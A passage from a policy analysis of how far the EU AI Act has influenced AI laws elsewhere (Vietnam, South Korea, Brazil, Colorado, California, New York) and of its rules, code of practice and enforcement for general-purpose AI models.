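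The Swiss choice is not entirely free of EU influence. Almada and Radu described how the EU instructed its negotiators to steer that convention towards the AI Act's approach. But any influence that reached Switzerland this way came through diplomacy and had little to do with the pull of the EU's market.

Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law. It takes part in the EU's single market without being an EU member, and adopting the market's rules is part of that arrangement, so this is not voluntary copying.

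### Where the bans and labels came from

Engler expected the bans to stay mostly in the EU. Of the four non-EU jurisdictions in the table, only Vietnam has enacted any. Two of Vietnam's bans resemble the EU's. One covers deception that manipulates people and seriously harms them, and the other covers exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people. Vietnam did not adopt the ban on social scoring, but it did ban falsified content that could seriously harm national security or public order, which is not on the EU's list.

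Brazil's bill also combines rules found in the AI Act with rules that are not. Both ban some forms of crime prediction, but the AI Act does not apply to military systems, so the bill's ban on autonomous weapons must have come from somewhere else.

Labelling rules have spread further, but their origin is harder to trace because China has required labels on deepfakes since 2023 and added broader rules in 2025. The wording of Vietnam's law, though, suggests the EU as its source. Like the AI Act, it requires providers to put machine-readable marks on generated sound, images and video, and deployers to add visible labels to realistic imitations of people or events. Both laws also make an exception for artistic works, where the label must not interfere with displaying or enjoying the work.

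South Korea's labelling rules are less clearly based on the EU's. The company that offers the service is responsible for labelling and can usually choose between a visible label and a hidden one. If it chooses a hidden one, it must still tell users once, in a form they can read. Deepfakes always need a notice that people can see or hear, and the guidelines call for a logo throughout an AI-generated video. Korea's exception for art is much like the EU's, but China, like Korea, combines visible and hidden labels. These similarities alone do not show which of the two Korea followed, if either.

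### Did companies ask for these laws?

Engler's mechanism, lobbying by companies that had already adopted the EU's rules, is unlikely to have produced any of these four laws, given their dates. Colorado passed its law in 2024, South Korea's parliament and Brazil's Senate voted in December of that year, and Vietnam's National Assembly voted a year later. The EU's high-risk duties still do not apply, so companies had little reason to reorganise around them before those votes.

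The lobbying on record sought to weaken or remove local AI rules, although companies could have lobbied in anticipation to bring those rules closer to Europe's. In Brazil, industry pushback had already weakened some of the high-risk provisions by the time Bologa wrote. In Colorado, companies helped to bring down the law.

There is better evidence that legislators and their advisers used the Act as a model. Brazil's bill reflects a draft that a commission of jurists wrote in 2022, according to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. In a client briefing on Vietnam's law, Rajah & Tann Asia credit the EU's text and mention no corporate campaign, although such a briefing might leave one out. South Korea's acceptance of EU assessments would suit multinationals, but there is no sign that any asked for it. On present evidence, none of these laws came about through Engler's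 mechanism, and they fit better under "normative power", the influence by example that Engler had set aside.

### Why so few have copied the whole Act

One explanation is that the Act is too complicated to copy. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar at the University of Turin whose argument Bologa summarises, points out that it combines product-safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a single statute. Even EU lawyers struggle with the result, which Pagallo calls a "patchwork effect". Polis had a similar complaint about Colorado's much shorter law. Vietnam's law avoids the problem by copying the outline of the EU's system in only 35 articles and leaving the government to fill in the details.

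Bologa also stresses cost. The Act makes companies spend money before they have sold anything, while the United Kingdom and Japan let them release a product and monitor it afterwards. Bologa overstates the burden by writing that start-ups must pay auditors before launch, since Almada and Radu note that providers usually assess their own high-risk systems. The documentation still costs money. In response to these costs, South Korea left out mandatory outside audits, while Vietnam kept them for some systems but promised to help small companies with the cost and give them free model documents.

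Almada and Radu's explanation starts with the EU's limited powers. The EU cannot pass a general law on AI simply to protect fundamental rights, but it can harmonise rules for its single market, so it wrote the Act as a product-safety law. Most countries have no such limits and can protect rights directly. Colorado's new law does something like this by giving people rights to an explanation, to correct data and to human review. Almada and Radu were writing in February 2024, before any of these laws had passed. They thought foreign legislatures were less likely than companies to spread the Act's approach, though countries short of technical expertise might still copy it to avoid designing their own.

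They thought such copying could do harm. Product-safety law typically measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. That works for a machine that might injure someone, but less well for discrimination or for many small intrusions that add up. A country that copies the Act may therefore believe it has protected people's rights when it has covered only the harms that fit this method.

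The EU has also lost the United States as a possible ally on AI regulation. President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the country still had no binding federal AI law later that year. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration accused international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and set out to export American AI to allies, according to Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*. In September 2026 Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, ruled out AI regulation at their meeting, according to Senado Notícias. These positions make a common international approach based on the Act less likely. It is harder to show that American pressure changed any particular law. South Korea, a close US ally, went ahead with its own AI law, and the US trade guide simply explains to exporters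 how to comply with it.

Mok adds that many governments now want their own language models, data rules and AI companies, and are therefore less willing to adopt foreign rules. Vietnam only partly fits this argument, because its law has many provisions for technological sovereignty but still uses the EU's categories.

High-risk categories are the best evidence that the Act has had a wide influence. Vietnam, South Korea, Brazil's Senate and Colorado in 2024 all singled out AI that could seriously affect people's lives and attached heavier duties to it. Bologa thinks other governments have adopted the EU's language of "trustworthy AI" but not its rules. It is hard to tell how much of this the EU caused, because lawmakers who worry about unfair hiring software could arrive at a high-risk category on their own. Siegmann and Anderljung excluded such independent choices even from their broad definition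 of the Brussels Effect. The evidence of EU influence is strongest for Vietnam, where the roles, assessment procedure and labelling rules all match the Act's. It is much weaker for Colorado, where the main resemblance was the idea of high-risk AI and the duties to manage it.

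## What happened with general-purpose AI models, which the report left out?

Engler's June 2022 forecast covered products, human services and disclosure, but not general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks and be built into many systems. The large language model behind a chatbot is one example. The Commission's original proposal did not single out these models either. It attached duties to risky uses like hiring, so it would have covered a model only once someone put it to such a use, as Engler explained that August in Brookings' *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022).

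The final Act regulates general-purpose AI models themselves. These rules have applied since August 2025, so they are an early test of Engler's reasoning, though Engler made no prediction about such models.

### The exchange in November 2022

By the autumn of 2022 the Council wanted developers of general-purpose models to manage risks, document their work and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. Engler and Anderljung discussed the idea three weeks before ChatGPT's release, in the debate hosted by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. Anderljung thought a de facto effect was potentially likely for foundation models. One reason, which Siegmann and Anderljung had already suggested, is that developers may want any product built on their model to meet certain EU requirements by default.

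Engler called the Council's draft "deeply confused", saying it had no real definition of general-purpose AI and dropped the Act's focus on risky uses without a clear justification. The next day, in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022), Engler added that one language model might search legal documents, write advertisements or grade essays, and that good initial design cannot make it fair in all these uses. Engler proposed that developers who sell a model for high-risk uses should hand over the model itself and its documentation, so that the customer could test it thoroughly and take full legal responsibility. Engler admitted that this would not address deepfakes or harassment and might make them slightly worse.

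Anderljung agreed that "general purpose" was probably the wrong category to regulate, but thought foundation models might eventually need their own rules, because poor security in one could harm every product built on it.

This was a disagreement about whether the rules would work. Engler did not say whether companies would follow them outside Europe, so later events cannot prove Engler right or wrong on that point. But the 2022 argument about products and platforms can be extended to general-purpose AI models.

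### One model, many filters

A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, and serves it worldwide. Such a model is closer to Engler's conveyor belt than to localised hiring software. If an EU rule affects training, offering a different model elsewhere would require a second training run. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", where a company changes something fundamental early in development and then has to maintain two sets of technology. Engler's reasoning therefore implies a stronger Brussels Effect for these models than for most of the systems in the 2022 report.

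The counter-argument is that companies can meet many duties without changing how they train a model. In the debate, Anderljung contrasted retraining a model from scratch with changing the filter on its outputs. A company can apply a filter only to European users, send a document only to European regulators, or launch in Europe a few months late, all at little cost. Anderljung also pointed out that even when retraining is expensive, companies may not settle on a single version for all markets. If the EU required models to learn from European data, companies would have to train a separate model for Europe and would have no reason to sell it elsewhere.

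### What the Act requires of model providers

All providers must document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also address dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Nagrath cites a count of twelve developers that have probably exceeded this threshold, seven of them American and one European.

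In *A Moving Target*, Leicht describes these rules as a last-minute addition that the technology soon made outdated, since much of the improvement in models now comes from computation after training. "Last-minute" is an exaggeration, because the Council was drafting such rules in 2022. The point about computation is stronger, because a threshold based on training computation may miss a model that becomes dangerous later.

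Some of the duties are hard to confine to Europe. If a developer leaves out websites whose owners object to AI training, the model will lack that material for users in Texas as well as in Spain. Developers also have to protect every copy of a model from theft, wherever it is stored, because a thief needs only one. Other duties are easy to confine, such as filing documents and reporting incidents to the EU. Reducing risk is easy to confine if a developer only filters the model's answers, but hard if it retrains the model.

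These rules bind foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, so only what those companies do elsewhere can count as a de facto effect. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may cover even models a company never releases publicly. That would extend the Act's legal reach, leaving less room for voluntary adoption.

### Who signed the code of practice

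Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign.

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed any part of the code. Meta's Joel Kaplan said it created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025).

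A company's signature on the EU code of practice is weak evidence of a Brussels Effect. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that refuse to sign still have to obey the Act, while those that sign can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing is therefore a sensible way to handle a legal duty in Europe, whatever a company does elsewhere.

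### From cooperation to enforcement

For the first year the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The office can also restrict a model's access to the market. Its evaluation unit started with 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

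According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It also asked some of the leading developers how they keep their models from being stolen, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

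Uuk reported that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents and what they had changed in response. An open letter that month urged the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market, which suggests that the EU had not yet taken those steps. The letter also noted that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. If the AI Office cannot check those declarations, some companies may skip the expensive duties even in Europe, and would then have little to extend to the rest of the world.

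### Have companies changed their models or documents worldwide?

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model exceeds a set risk threshold. These frameworks are available worldwide, but the EU's code did not cause developers to publish them. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The code made the practice harder to abandon because signatories now have to answer to a regulator.

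The training-data summaries are a better test, since developers had rarely published anything similar. The Act has had less effect on this than lawmakers hoped. Euractiv found that many developers had provided only brief information or none at all, and some of the Commission's August requests went to companies that had not published the form. Even a full summary would prove little about voluntary adoption, because the Act requires companies to publish it, and a public web page is visible everywhere. California has also had its own law on disclosing training data since January 2026.

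The best evidence of a de facto effect would be a model that a developer trained differently because of the Act and then sold worldwide. No developer is known to have described doing this. Developers may well have done it without saying so, particularly with copyright, but lawsuits from authors and publishers in the United States also gave them a reason to change how they trained their models.

### Products kept out of Europe

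Companies sometimes hold back AI products from Europe, but they rarely give the AI Act as the reason. In June 2026 Apple said it would not bring its Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU for now, and gave no date. According to Stan's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026), Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and said regulators had rejected all its proposals. Brussels blamed Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

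Privacy law is another common reason for delayed releases, and the one given in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). In 2024 Meta kept its Llama models that handle images out of the EU, complaining of an unpredictable regulatory environment, while it was in dispute with European regulators over training on users' data.

One later case is less clear. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on a delay in September, but the delay seems to have concerned access for cybersecurity purposes, and there is no evidence that the Act caused it.

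These cases partly support the counter-argument because they show that companies can set separate launch dates and features for Europe, but they aren't evidence that companies train separate models for it. If Europe later gets the same model Americans have been using, any EU rule that affected the model's training has affected Americans too.

### Similar laws in California, New York and South Korea

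Three other jurisdictions have passed rules for developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only these models, while South Korea's rules are part of its broader AI Basic Act.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that triggers the rules | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | As in California | 10²⁶, plus other criteria |
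| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Published | Published | Not published, but companies report to the science ministry |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | None set |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 30 million won |
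| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 |

The laws overlap most on safety frameworks, which the companies had invented themselves. SB 53's findings describe publishing a framework as an established practice among major developers, but note that not all of them report enough. The findings also credit a report on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, announced the main amendments as a response to that report on 9 July 2025, a day before the EU published its final code. Californians could have borrowed from drafts of the code, which had circulated since November 2024, but the bill's findings point to the companies and the governor's experts as its sources.

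In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This closely resembles the lobbying that Engler described, but it had little visible effect on the law. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules, but not with the EU's.

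New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, also before the EU had finished its code. Assembly member Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, presented it as a way to hold companies to promises they had already made. The final text was modeled on California's SB 53 rather than on the EU's rules. Governor Kathy Hochul had agreed to that rewrite with lawmakers by the time she signed the bill that December, and she said it built on California's framework.

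The EU may have had more influence in South Korea, whose parliament passed its own AI law in December 2024, six months after the EU adopted the AI Act. Both laws impose extra safety duties on AI trained with more than a set amount of computation. But Korea's threshold is ten times higher and matches the one in President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Korea had also hosted the Seoul summit, where the Korean companies Naver and Samsung were among those that promised to publish safety frameworks.
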